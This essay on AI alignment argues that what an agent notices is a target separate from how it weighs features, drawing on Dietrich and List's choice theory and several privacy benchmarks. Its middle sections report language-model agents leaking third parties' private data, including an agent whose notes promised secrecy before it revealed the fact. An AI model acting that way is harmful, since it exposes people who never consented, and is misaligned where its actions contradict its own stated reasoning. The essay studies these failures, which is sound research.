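# Situation construal and preference weights as separate targets of AI alignment

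## What it means to notice a feature and what it means to weigh it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. "Values" is too vague to build on, so every approach has to pick something more definite for the system to match, called its alignment target. Most approaches pick preferences, meaning which of two outcomes a person would rather have and how strongly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe this as the dominant practice and argue for instead aligning a system with the standards that suit its social role, such as the role of an assistant.

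A person's choice depends on which considerations occur to them and how much they care about each. Two office workers can fully agree that customers' privacy matters more than saving an hour, yet one of them may still forward a customer list to a supplier because it never occurred to her that the list was other people's data. Trying to change her values would make little sense, because she already cares about privacy. Similarly, what an AI system treats as relevant may need to be aligned separately from how it trades one consideration off against another. Work that bears on this question is spread across robotics, cognitive science, economics and privacy research, mostly under other names.

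An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a robot, or a language model that reads mail and sends messages for someone. A feature is any property of an option, an outcome or a situation that could bear on a choice, such as a price, a delay, or the presence of a customer's phone number. Preference weights, or tradeoff weights, determine how much each feature counts against the others once an agent takes it into account. A construal is the agent's working representation of a situation, which covers both the features it includes and how it classifies what is going on. For example, an agent could classify the same email as "an update for the boss" or "a disclosure of medical records". Salience is the degree to which a feature enters the decision in a given context, whatever its weight.

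### From preferences to a reward model

Engineers usually express preferences as a reward function, a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, higher for better. Nobody can write such a rule by hand for something as loosely defined as a good email, so developers learn it from people's choices. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person picks, and fit a function called a reward model, usually a neural network, to those picks.

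Fitting requires an assumption about how picks relate to scores. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality: the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two answers a and b with scores r(a) and r(b), that gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(a) − r(b))))

The parameter β stands for the person's consistency. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to picking the higher-scoring answer every time. With β set to 1, an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and an answer that scores five points higher wins more than 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the picks people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. Developers then use the reward model to train another system to produce answers that score well.

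The procedure records a person's verdicts but not what the person was looking at when they gave them. The reward function has a related limit, since it can only assign value to what the description of the state contains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of wanting to keep a promise. The promise was made in the past, so a standard reward function cannot easily give it any value unless somebody has built it into the description of the present state.

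Robotics researchers have distinguished the description from the reward most explicitly. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot carrying a coffee mug, which may consider how efficiently it moves, which way the mug tilts and how far it stays from the user's possessions. A person turns observations into a representation, φ_H, to which they apply their reward function, r_H. A robot with a different representation, φ_R, interprets the person's comparisons as if they were about φ_R, and may infer the wrong reward. In another example, a robot with the reward "maximize dust collected" dumps its dust on the floor so that it can sweep it up again. Bobu and colleagues trace this fault to the robot's representation, which includes the dust collected but not the dust added, so no weight on the dust collected will correct it.

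### A model with separate parts

A very small model is enough to keep the two parts distinct. The value of option x in context K is

V(x, K) = Σᵢ mᵢ(K) · wᵢ · fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is how much of feature i the option has, wᵢ is the weight of that feature, and mᵢ(K) is 1 if the agent takes the feature into account in context K and 0 if it does not. The agent picks the option with the highest value. The rule that sets the m's for each context is the salience function. Where an m is 0 because the agent has not considered the feature, the agent chooses as if the feature were absent. This is feature non-attendance, though choice modellers say "attribute non-attendance".

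Suppose a supplier asks an assistant for last month's orders, and the file also contains customers' names and addresses. The assistant can send the full file, or put some effort into redacting it and answer more slowly. Three features matter: time saved (weight 2), effort (weight −1) and exposure of a third party's data (weight −6).

| Option | Time saved | Cost | Exposure | Value if the agent notices all three | Value if it misses the exposure |
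|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 − 0 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Redacted file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

An agent that notices everything redacts the file, by a margin of one point, but an agent with the same weights that misses the exposure sends the full file, by a margin of five. The second agent's concern for privacy doesn't affect this result. Even if its weight on exposure were −600 instead of −6, the full file would still score 6 and the redacted file 1.

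The model is crude, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to at least two things in it. It puts every feature on one scale, though some values may have no common measure. It also treats each feature as directly observable, but to judge an action "helpful" one has to work out what the other person was trying to do. They propose instead that a person evaluates the options under several concepts, puts the results on a common scale where possible, and then decides. The m's would come before the first of these stages and determine which evaluations the person runs at all. The distinction between noticing a feature and weighing it therefore still holds in a richer account of values, and economists have a more general theory in which salience and preference are separate parts.

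### Five agents that send the full file

Exposure enters the model as the product m₃ · w₃ · f₃, which is zero if any factor is zero, and this alone gives three different agents.

The *unnoticing* agent has m₃ = 0. It cares about third parties and would see the names if it looked, but it does not consider exposure. The *indifferent* agent has m₃ = 1 and w₃ = 0, so it sees the names and sends them anyway. Any weight weaker than −5 has the same outcome. At −4, for example, the full file still wins by 2 to 1. The *misinformed* agent considers exposure and gives it the full weight of −6, but wrongly believes that the file holds no personal data, so it sets f₃ to 0. It may send the full file even if it has doubts. If it assigns exposure a probability of p, the full file is worth 6 − 6p, which beats the redacted file for any p below five in six.

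It is easy to find cases where people fail to notice a feature, or notice it and don't care. In *Your Data Is My Data*, Kamleitner and Mitchell (2019) collected two dozen cases in which someone passes on what belongs to somebody else. They concluded that protecting other people's data takes three steps in order: the sharer has to realize that a transfer is happening, recognize that others have rights in the data, and respect those rights. In one case, a person who wants a crossword app reads that it will take all their contacts and presses "accept" without a second thought. In another, a person knows that a communication app collects other people's data but installs it because all their friends have it. Although both people accept the transfer, Kamleitner and Mitchell attribute the first case to a failure to recognize others' rights and the second to a failure to respect them, and they suggest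 different remedies for each. One remedy they list for a failure of respect is to anonymise the data before passing it on, as with the redacted file.

The agent *without the concept* has no idea of third-party data, so its sum includes only time and cost, with no m₃ to switch on. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what a person values, or is even capable of valuing, depends on the concepts they are using. A follow-up, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), concludes that humans and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can attempt to align values. In practice, a model may have only a partial grasp of a concept. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open language models on short scenarios involving data such as group photos and contact lists. Six of the eight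 were right more than 90% of the time when asked whether the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% when asked to name the other people affected. The yes-or-no result is weak evidence because the right answer was always yes. Naming the people is a better test of whether a model can use the concept. The models tested were fairly small and are now old.

The last agent *knows but does not apply*. It answers correctly when asked whether the file exposes customers, but still sends the file when given the task. In the model, this depends on K, with m₃ equal to 1 in the context of a question and 0 in the context of a task.

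Language models supplied an early example of such an agent. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) built 493 situations in which an assistant comes across something private, such as a user's lunch with a recruiter, and then has to write to a person who should not hear of it. GPT-4 correctly answered about 98% of the questions about whether sharing was acceptable, but it leaked the information in about 26% of cases when it had to write the message itself. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) looked for the same gap inside four small open models. It trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it reads, and these separated appropriate from inappropriate disclosures almost perfectly on the paper's own test material. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, still disclosed private information in 42.5% of role-played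 scenarios. A classifier's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network used it when writing its reply.

### The cueing test

All five agents send the same file, so an observer who sees only the choice may be unable to tell them apart. They differ in what would change their minds, which suggests running a cueing test. In this test, an experimenter points out a feature, without adding facts or incentives, to see whether the choice changes. For the assistant, the cue might be "Consider whether this file contains other people's data." This cue doesn't reveal whether the file contains such data, and it comes with no reward or penalty.

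| Agent | Likely response to the cue | What would change its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticing | Redacts | The cue itself |
| Indifferent | Sends the full file | A stronger weight on exposure, or a penalty that outweighs the time saved |
| Misinformed | Considers the matter, concludes there is no such data, sends the full file | Evidence, such as the page with the names on it |
| Without the concept | Sends the full file, since the cue means nothing to it | Learning the concept, and then coming to give it weight |
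| Knows but does not apply | Agrees if the cue comes as a separate question; redacts only if the answer reaches the decision | A step in the task that makes it use what it knows |

If an agent changes its choice after a clean cue, one that only draws attention to a feature, that is evidence that it had failed to notice the feature. An unchanged choice is harder to interpret, because several kinds of agent would respond that way. Clean cues are also rare. People often hear "have you thought about the customers?" as a rebuke, which adds an incentive, and a language model may well take the same words as an instruction.

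Franz and Benlian (2022), in *Exploring interdependent privacy*, came fairly close to isolating the effect of noticing in people. They showed 330 Instagram users a mock prompt asking for access to their address book. Of those who saw the ordinary prompt, 18.7% said they would allow access, compared with 7.9% of those who saw a version that drew attention to the contacts. Among the people who declined, the number who cited their contacts' rights rose from 8 to 33, as one would expect if the prompt had made the contacts salient. But the altered prompt also listed what Instagram would receive (phone numbers, email addresses, birthdays) and made people tick a box confirming that they had their contacts' consent. The list could have corrected a false belief. The box added a small obstacle, and anyone who had not asked their contacts would have had to tell a small lie to tick it. Some of the drop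 may therefore have come from people who were misinformed or mildly indifferent. The choice was also hypothetical.

For language models, the nearest thing to a cue is often a general reminder to protect privacy, which does very little. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, it reduced GPT-4's leak rate from 26.4% to 24.5%. Newer models respond in much the same way. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) gave agents thousands of office tasks and added such an instruction for three models. The share of steps without a privacy failure changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less useful and no more private. A general reminder is a poor cue, though, because it bears on how much weight the agent gives privacy and doesn't identify the item in the file where privacy is at stake.

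Adding a planning stage before the agent acts did reduce privacy failures, by 53% to 80% across six models. For each item of data, the planner notes whom it concerns, where it came from, why it was collected and who would receive it. The planner also blocks high-risk disclosures of third parties' data, however useful they would be, which in the simple model is a very large negative weight. Staab and colleagues set out to reduce leaks, and their method changes both what the agent notices and how it weighs it, so the result does not prove that the agents had merely failed to notice.

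### What a construal can leave out

Cognitive scientists use "construal" to mean a little more than a list of features with some switched off. According to *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), a planner with limited capacity builds a picture of the task that balances simplicity against usefulness, and this explains which obstacles in a maze people are aware of and can later recall. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the idea to driving. A driver overtaking a car might picture only that car. A picture that also includes the other cars on the road is more useful, because the simpler one can lead to a crash in the passing lane.

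A wall in a maze and a car in the next lane are facts about how the world works, and a plan that leaves one out fails by the planner's own standards. The tilt of the mug and the customers' exposure are properties by which someone judges outcomes. An assistant that leaves out the exposure still predicts everything else correctly, including that the file will arrive, the supplier will be satisfied and the task will be done. It gets no sign that it missed something, which is a reason to expect such omissions to last longer.

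In a pilot test by Staab and colleagues, a meeting agenda mentioned procedure deviations and remediation actions, and from those words a manager could work out that he was the subject of a confidential audit. An agent might look for exposure in that agenda, care about it, and still find none, because its picture of the situation omits what the manager already knows. The simple model would class this agent as misinformed, although nobody has told it anything false. An agent can also misclassify its own action. *AgentTell* (2026) reports on web-browsing agents that had learned a private fact about their user. In 1,383 sessions the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the fact, but it revealed the fact in 56.7% of those sessions. One agent resolved to proceed "without sharing this plan info with the new site" and then opened the help page for that plan. It had noticed the fact and,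 judging by its notes, meant to protect it, but it apparently did not count a click as sharing.

Current agents can fail more seriously than the worked example suggests. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-6 Astra that had to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. It found the candidate's background-check record along the way and sent that too. Over 936 tasks, twelve agents leaked protected information in 32.5% to 94.4% of cases. The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences.

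The agents may notice the kinds of data everyone knows to be sensitive and overlook the rest, or they may notice all of it and give personal preferences a low weight. The percentages fit both readings, and a developer would need to know which is right before deciding what to train. On a more sceptical view, the two readings don't really differ, because only the product of m and w affects the decision, and an agent that really cared about other people's preferences would have looked out for them. Construal and weights would then be one target rather than two.

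## A theory of choice with separate parts for salience and preference

In the simple model, salience and weight are two numbers multiplied together, so a sceptic can easily treat them as one. They cannot be combined this way in Dietrich and List's theory, where salience is a set of properties and preference is a ranking. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the most general version of the theory, which was developed to explain people's choices. It builds on the economist Kelvin Lancaster's proposal in the 1960s that consumers want goods for their characteristics. Dietrich and List add that the characteristics that count can change with context.

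### An agent as a pair

Classical rational choice theory explains an agent's choices by a preference relation, which ranks the options, and assumes that the agent always takes the highest-ranked option available. Some ordinary behaviour fits no such ranking. Suppose someone takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but takes the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. A single ranking would have to put the apple at least level with the banana and also below it. The economist Amartya Sen gives another example, a polite dinner guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so whether he takes a given slice depends on which other slices are available.

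Dietrich and List think the classical theory fails here because it doesn't account for how an agent perceives the options. In their theory a context, K, consists of the options on offer and, if the modeller wishes, other facts about the setting, such as background music or whether the agent is drunk. An option can have three kinds of property in a context. An option property belongs to the option in every context, such as a yoghurt being low-fat. A context property is the same for every option in the context, such as the shop stocking premium brands. A relational property depends on both the option and the context, such as a yoghurt being the cheapest on the shelf. Exposing customers, in the earlier example, is a relational property because sending the same file exposes them when the recipient is a supplier but not when the recipient is the colleague who compiled it.

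An agent is then a pair. One member is a salience function M, which assigns to each context the set of properties M(K) that the agent takes into account there. The other is a "fundamental" preference relation, a single ranking of bundles of properties that stays the same in every context. If P(x, K) is the set of all the properties that option x has in context K, the agent perceives the option as

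x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

which is the set of properties that x has and the agent takes into account. The agent chooses any option whose perceived bundle ranks at least as high as every other perceived bundle on offer:

C(K) = {x in K : x_K ≥ y_K for every y in K}

A shopper might perceive one yoghurt as {low-fat, fruit-flavoured} and another as {full-fat, vanilla-flavoured, artificially sweetened}, and choose by comparing those two bundles. Each yoghurt also either comes from a sustainable farm or doesn't, but for many shoppers this property is outside M(K) and so doesn't affect their choice.

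The theory puts one constraint on M. If two contexts have the same context properties, M must pick out the same set in both. So a modeller who claims that an agent noticed something on Monday but missed it on Tuesday must identify a difference between the two contexts that could explain the change.

### The fruit basket

Dietrich and List illustrate the theory with four dinner guests who choose from a basket of fruit. A fruit's being big, medium or small is an option property. Being polite to take is a relational property, which a fruit has if it is not the last of its kind in the basket. Whether the basket offers something covered in chocolate is a context property. Suppose the basket first holds two small apples and one big banana, and the host then adds a small chocolate-covered pear.

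| Guest | Takes into account without chocolate | Takes into account with chocolate | Choice before the pear | Choice after the pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Size | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Size, politeness | Size, politeness | An apple | An apple |
| Coco | Nothing | Size | Any fruit | Banana |
| William | Size, politeness | Size | An apple | Banana |

Pauline and William have exactly the same preference relation. From best to worst, it is

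{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}

Before the pear arrives, both of them perceive each apple as {small, polite}. They perceive the banana as {big}, because it is the only banana and taking it would be rude. Both rank {small, polite} above {big}, so each takes an apple.

The pear does not change Pauline's choice. It is also the last of its kind, so she perceives it as {small} and still takes an apple. For William, the smell of chocolate removes politeness from M(K). He now perceives the apples and the pear as {small} and the banana as {big}, and he takes the banana. He passes over the chocolate as well as the apples, so he is not after the chocolate itself.

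William's ranking is the same after the pear as before it, and it still puts any polite choice ahead of any impolite one, regardless of size. More concern for politeness therefore could not help him. The same is true of the assistant that misses the customers' names. Whenever there is chocolate about, William also behaves exactly like Bonnie, who never considers politeness. A host who served chocolate at every dinner could not tell from their choices which of them cares about politeness.

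### Two ways for context to matter

Pauline will take a banana from one basket and leave the same banana in another, so her choices depend on context. Yet her M is constant, since she always considers size and politeness. Dietrich and List call her motivation *context-related*, meaning that she takes into account facts about the context or about how an option relates to it. Coco's motivation is *context-variant*, meaning that the set of things he takes into account changes. He cares only about size, and only when chocolate has made him hungry. William's motivation is both context-related and context-variant, and Bonnie's is neither.

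The chocolate determines what William takes into account, but "chocolate on offer" is never one of the properties he weighs. If asked why he took the banana, he could truthfully say that it was the biggest fruit, and he might not know that the smell of the chocolate had affected his choice.

Dietrich and List associate context-variance with bounded rationality, including framing effects, and context-relatedness with more sophisticated behaviour such as following norms, though they allow exceptions to both. The distinction helps in judging an AI system that acts differently in different settings. An assistant that gives a customer her own address but withholds it from a supplier resembles Pauline, because it applies the same consideration to different facts. An assistant that recognises a disclosure when asked about it but overlooks the same disclosure during a task resembles William. To describe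 this second assistant, the theory needs a context property that distinguishes the two settings, such as "somebody has asked a question".

### Which patterns of choice fit

A theory with two adjustable parts needs some limit on what it can accommodate, and Theorem 1 of Dietrich and List provides one. The theorem applies relative to a set of properties the modeller has fixed in advance, and it rests on three axioms.

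Under Axiom 1, an agent treats two options in a given context alike if they have the same properties in that context. Under Axiom 2, if two contexts offer the same bundles of properties, the agent chooses the same bundles in both. Axiom 3 applies when a context offers a bundle X and, for every other bundle on offer there, the agent has chosen X in some context where that other bundle was also available. The agent must then choose X in this context too. Axiom 3 implies Axiom 2, so the theorem mentions only Axioms 1 and 3. It states that some pair of a salience function and a preference relation reproduces an agent's choices if and only if those choices satisfy these two axioms. More than one pair may reproduce the same choices.

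The axioms concern all the properties in the modeller's set, salient or not, so an observer can check them without knowing what the agent noticed. Suppose the modeller uses the five fruit properties, and every basket has no chocolate and at least two fruits of every kind, so that every choice is polite. A guest who takes small apples but always refuses small bananas violates Axiom 1, because the two fruits have identical properties. A guest who takes a big fruit when all three sizes are available, but a small one when only big and small are, violates Axiom 3. No salience function can account for either guest's choices unless the modeller adds a property such as "is an apple".

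William passes. "Chocolate on offer" is a property of every fruit in a basket with chocolate and of no fruit in a basket without it, so the two kinds of basket never share a bundle, and Axiom 3 does not constrain choices between them. The theory requires an agent to be consistent among contexts with the same context properties, but allows it to choose quite differently when one of those properties changes.

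### One ranking, different conduct

The weighted sum from the simple model is a special case of this approach. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, treat options as points on several continuous dimensions, of which only a set S is salient. They assume that an agent is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension. They also assume, roughly, that making further dimensions salient can change a preference only if the options differ on some of them. If at least three dimensions can affect choice on their own, these assumptions hold exactly when the agent ranks options by

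u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summed over the dimensions j in S

where v_j is the value the agent puts on a position along dimension j. The same v_j applies whatever else is salient. That is a substantive claim about psychology, and it could be false. If drawing an assistant's attention to third parties also changed how much it valued speed, no fixed set of value functions would describe it. The later, more general theory ranks whole bundles, so the importance of one property can depend on which others the agent has in view.

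People who rank outcomes in the same way can seem to differ in character because different features of those outcomes are salient to them. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose every player ranks outcomes by the sum of the payoffs that are salient to her. A player who attends only to her own payoff compares 3 with 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 with 0 if the other defects, so she defects either way. A player who attends to both payoffs compares totals of 4 and 3 in the first case and 3 and 2 in the second, so she cooperates either way. The example shows only that differences in salience could produce selfish and cooperative behaviour, since one could equally describe the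 defector as seeing the other player's payoff and giving it no weight.

The theory also has a normative use, which comes close to treating construal as a separate target. Dietrich and List compare an agent's actual function from contexts to salient properties with an ideal function, which gives the properties the agent ought to consider in each context. They separately consider which rankings are admissible. Moral theories can differ in either respect. For example, two rules for evaluating a society, one based on its worst-off member and the other on its best-off member, can share the ranking "more is better" and differ only in whose share is relevant.

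An agent can therefore go wrong in one part but not the other. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes someone who acts on the right considerations but weighs them wrongly, and someone who weighs considerations correctly but acts on the wrong ones. It applies the same idea to two people who still disagree after sharing all their information. They may disagree about which considerations count, or about their relative importance. Deliberation can bring an overlooked consideration to someone's attention, but the paper leaves open whether it can also change how they weigh considerations.

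### Why noticing is not the same as learning

Dietrich and List argue that a person's preferences can change because different considerations become salient to her, even if her beliefs stay the same. Economists usually explain a change of preference by new information. On their account, her basic preferences stay fixed, and she switches options because she has learned something about where each will lead. But a voter may know where the parties stand on religious questions and still vote on economic policy alone until religion begins to matter to her. Car buyers already knew that SUVs burned a lot of fuel when climate change became a political issue and many of them switched to small cars. A consideration can also stop mattering, as when a poor person grows rich and loses interest in poverty while remembering everything she knew about it.

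These are illustrations more than evidence. Petrol prices were rising too, and Dietrich and List only presume that a change in car buyers' preferences would remain after allowing for the cost. Their formal arguments, in *Where do preferences come from?*, are stronger. Someone who changes her mind by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, must already have given some probability to every outcome she later takes seriously, so she cannot have been unaware of any of them. Evidence also rules possibilities out and does not bring them back. William is polite before the pear arrives, rude while it is there, and polite again once someone has eaten it. No sequence of discoveries would take him through those stages, unless each dinner counted as a new set of possibilities.

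Another argument is that people foresee changes in their own preferences. A man fighting alcohol addiction stays out of a bar because he expects that once he is inside, the attractions of wine will become salient and reverse his preference against drinking. An agent with fixed preferences over whole courses of action would have no such reversal to guard against.

A defender of fixed preferences can still include the smell of chocolate in the description of the outcome and say that William has always preferred big bananas in the presence of chocolate. Dietrich and List reply that the agent would then need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes, which is psychologically implausible. This objection weakens the defence but does not refute it. In their survey *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli observe that models with stable preferences and models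 with changing ones might predict the same behaviour and still differ profoundly as descriptions of an agent. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change what William does. If chocolate makes him stop thinking about politeness, reminding him might be enough, but a reminder would not change a fixed preference for big bananas near chocolate.

The general theory cannot represent the misinformed agent, which wrongly believes the file holds no personal data. A perceived option contains only properties that the option really has, so the agent can overlook a property but cannot perceive one that the option lacks. Dietrich and List had already allowed for such mistakes in their 2011 model by letting agents rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. With lotteries added, showing an assistant the page of names gives it new information and so changes the probabilities,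 while prompting it to think about third parties changes what is salient and so changes the set S.

### Could the options simply be bundles?

If agents perceive options as bundles of properties, a critic may ask why not define the options as those bundles. Choice would then be classical, with one ranking and no salience function.

Dietrich and List give three replies. First, the modeller does not know in advance how the agent will perceive an option, and can at most infer it afterwards from choices. Second, the same agent may perceive the same option through different properties on different occasions. Third, an option's relational properties change with the other options available, so what is in an obvious sense the same slice of cake would have to count as two different slices, depending on whether there was a larger one on the plate.

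Dietrich and List had already conceded part of the critic's point by offering an alternative reading, in which the agent has stable preferences over "subjective" alternatives and a perception function maps each real option to one of these in each context. Someone who cannot tell a café latte from a flat white maps both to the same subjective alternative and is indifferent between them. Dietrich and List leave the choice between the two readings to psychology. Which reading is right hardly matters for alignment, because the critic's version still needs a rule for which bundle the agent takes each option to be in each context. That rule plays the same role as the salience function, and it can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

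### Whether the theory can explain anything

Theorem 1 limits an agent's choices only relative to a set of properties, and a modeller can include as many properties as she likes. She could include one for every pairing of an option with a context, such as "being the banana in the basket at Tuesday's dinner", treat them all as salient in every context, and rank them to match the agent's choices. The axioms would then rule out no pattern of choice. Dietrich and List describe this construction themselves and agree that it explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that the agent took the banana because it preferred to take it.

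Part of their defence is that the classical theory has the same weakness. If an option counts as a new one in each new context, no two choices can conflict, and some ranking will fit any behaviour. Scientific theories in general depend on background assumptions, which a stubborn supporter can always adjust. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier postulated an extra planet, Vulcan, to save Newton's theory.

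Modest restrictions are enough to make the theory testable. Dietrich and List point out that if at most three properties can be salient at once, an agent can sort options into no more than 2³ = 8 levels. Someone who strictly ranked nine options in one state of mind would refute the hypothesis that only three properties can be salient.

The theory can also predict choices that a ranking of familiar options doesn't cover. A ranking of apples and bananas implies nothing about mangoes, but someone who knows that Bonnie looks only at size can predict which mango she will take from a basket, provided that what she takes into account does not change in the new setting. Dietrich and List warn that it might change. If none of the observed contexts offered luxury goods, the observations cannot show how luxury goods affect the agent's motivation. Similarly, William would pass any number of politeness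 tests at dinners without chocolate, but those tests would not show how he behaves when chocolate is offered.

These replies answer the charge, but they leave the theory constrained only by a list of properties that affect salience, which someone has to draw up before looking at the results. A developer who sees an assistant leak a phone number might then add "the request was marked urgent" to the list. That addition explains very little until it correctly predicts another leak.

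### Schwarz's doubts

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is broadly sympathetic to the theory. He regards it as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of applied decision analysis, with some added flexibility about which attributes count. He questions how much that flexibility achieves. For example, he says that it isn't needed to explain behaviour that depends on the menu. Pauline's case shows that he is right, because her choices depend on the menu even though her M never changes.

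Schwarz also doubts the account of framing. A frame changes neither the options nor the facts, so the properties that explain its effect would have to differ only in description. He worries that an outcome may then no longer determine which properties it has. Dietrich and List's theory does allow such properties, and treats "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" as two properties although every food that has one also has the other. The food therefore still determines which properties it has, and the label determines which of the two is salient.

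However, when two frames describe the same fact in different words, the theory has to attribute part of their effect to preference. Suppose a shopper prefers a yoghurt to a biscuit when the yoghurt's label reads "80% fat-free", but prefers the biscuit when the label reads "20% fat". Neither description fits the biscuit, so she perceives it as an empty bundle both times. Her ranking must then put {80% fat-free} above the empty bundle and the empty bundle above {20% fat}, even though both labels describe the same fact. The salience function alone cannot produce this reversal, so her preference relation must itself be sensitive to wording, and few people would call that sensitivity one of her values. The problem does not arise when the frames bring out different facts, such as the taste in one case and the price in the other.

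In another of Schwarz's examples, someone carries an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a good reason to carry it, but she doesn't value the rain, which would be there with or without the umbrella. She values staying warm and dry. Schwarz concludes that some reasons are things that ultimately matter to an agent, while others are signs that an option will promote those things. Dietrich and List model only the first kind. Construal in the wider sense has to cover both. In the supplier's file, harm to customers corresponds to getting wet, and a column headed "home address" corresponds to the rain. An assistant could be attending to the customers' interests and still miss the column.

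Schwarz's most serious doubt is about what it means for a property to be salient, or "selected" in his terms. Suppose you prefer coffee to tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. A model in which cup colour is the only selected property predicts your choice just as well as one in which taste is. Swapping the cups would expose that mistake, but Schwarz wants a definition of selection, and he finds no informative one in the theory. He suggests that the theory could define a property as selected if and only if it is a reason for the agent's preference. On that definition, selection cannot be used to explain what reasons are, and its connection to attention becomes unclear.

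*Where do preferences come from?* deliberately treats salience as a primitive of the formal theory and leaves the question of what produces it to psychology. Dietrich and List sketch three possible answers in their 2013 paper. A consideration might motivate an agent as soon as the agent has the concept, or only once the agent grasps what it is like, since a policy maker may know that an invasion means war without really understanding war. Or it might motivate the agent only when the agent actively attends to it. None of these is a full theory, but one can describe both having a concept and paying attention without mentioning the agent's reasons.

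Whether the theory supports two targets or one depends on how M(K) is defined. On the attention account, M(K) includes exposure for the indifferent agent, whose ranking ignores it, but not for the unnoticing agent. On Schwarz's definition, M(K) excludes exposure for both agents, because it is not a reason for either of them, and the two become indistinguishable. Dietrich and List invite Schwarz's reading when they describe M(K) as the properties the agent "cares about" in a context. Their theory keeps salience and preference apart only if an agent can notice a property without caring about it.

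## Whether what an agent notices depends on what it values

Someone could care about a thing without noticing it, or notice it without caring, but such people may be rare. A parent can pick out her own child's cry in a noisy playground because she cares about the child. If caring usually directs attention like this, an AI system with the right preference weights would also come to notice the right features, and developers would not need to align its construal of situations separately.

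### The argument for two targets

The case for separate targets comes down to a short argument, in the vocabulary that Dietrich and List developed for people's choices.

1. An agent chooses on the basis of the features it takes into account.
2. Those features can vary while the agent's ranking of bundles of features stays the same.
3. Some interventions change what the agent takes into account and leave its ranking alone, while others do the reverse.
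4. So aligning an agent's ranking does not by itself align what it takes into account, and aligning what it takes into account does not align its ranking.

The opening premise is close to a definition. William, the dinner guest who forgets his manners when he smells chocolate, shows that what an agent notices could vary while its preference ranking stays the same, but William is invented. A reminder and a fine seem to work on people in different ways, but real interventions tend to mix the two, as the altered Instagram prompt did.

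To reject the conclusion that construal and preference weights are separate targets, a critic would have to show that an agent's preferences determine what it notices, or that nobody can change one without changing the other. A correlation between the two would not be enough. Height and weight are correlated, but people can lose weight without getting shorter.

### Noticing what is worth the effort

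The most precise account of how noticing might follow from wanting comes from cognitive science. According to *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a planner with limited capacity should choose the construal with the highest value of representation, or VOR:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is a construal, the set of cause-and-effect relationships that the planner includes. π_c is the plan that would be best if those were the only relationships. U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the real task, and C(c) is the effort of holding the construal in mind, which in the basic version is the number of relationships it includes. Someone moving a coffee table might picture what happens when she pulls on it but leave out the couch behind her. Her plan looks fine to her, but U(π_c) is low because in the real room she backs into the couch.

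The researchers tested this theory, which they call value-guided construal, with mazes. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, earning ten cents for each maze they finished promptly. Each maze had seven obstacles, all visible from the start, so nobody overlooked one for lack of information. Afterwards, participants saw the maze again with one obstacle highlighted and rated how aware of it they had been. The model subtracted one point for each step and one for each obstacle held in mind, so an obstacle was worth including, roughly, if leaving it out would waste more than one step. The model divided the 84 obstacles into those a good planner would probably include and those it would probably ignore, and this division matched participants' reports fairly well (an effect size of 0.52, which is large by convention).

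People might remember an obstacle simply because they passed close to it, so the researchers designed mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best one. They then asked 78 people which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just finished. The theory predicted how often people answered correctly and how confident they were. These predictions held after the researchers controlled for the answers of 88 people who had only looked at the same patterns and 80 who had followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's route without planning. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the theory marked as relevant. The researchers also tested ten rival explanations, such as distance from the goal, and the theory was the most important or second most important predictor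 on all nine measures.

These results complicate the argument, because people noticed what helped them get what they wanted. We can apply the theory to the assistant with the customer file by treating "sending the full file exposes the customers" as an effect that the assistant can include or leave out. It sends the full file if it leaves the effect out, and whichever file is actually better if it includes it. The gain from noticing is how much better the second result is than the first.

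| Weight on exposure | Real value of sending the full file | Real value of the better file | Gain from noticing |
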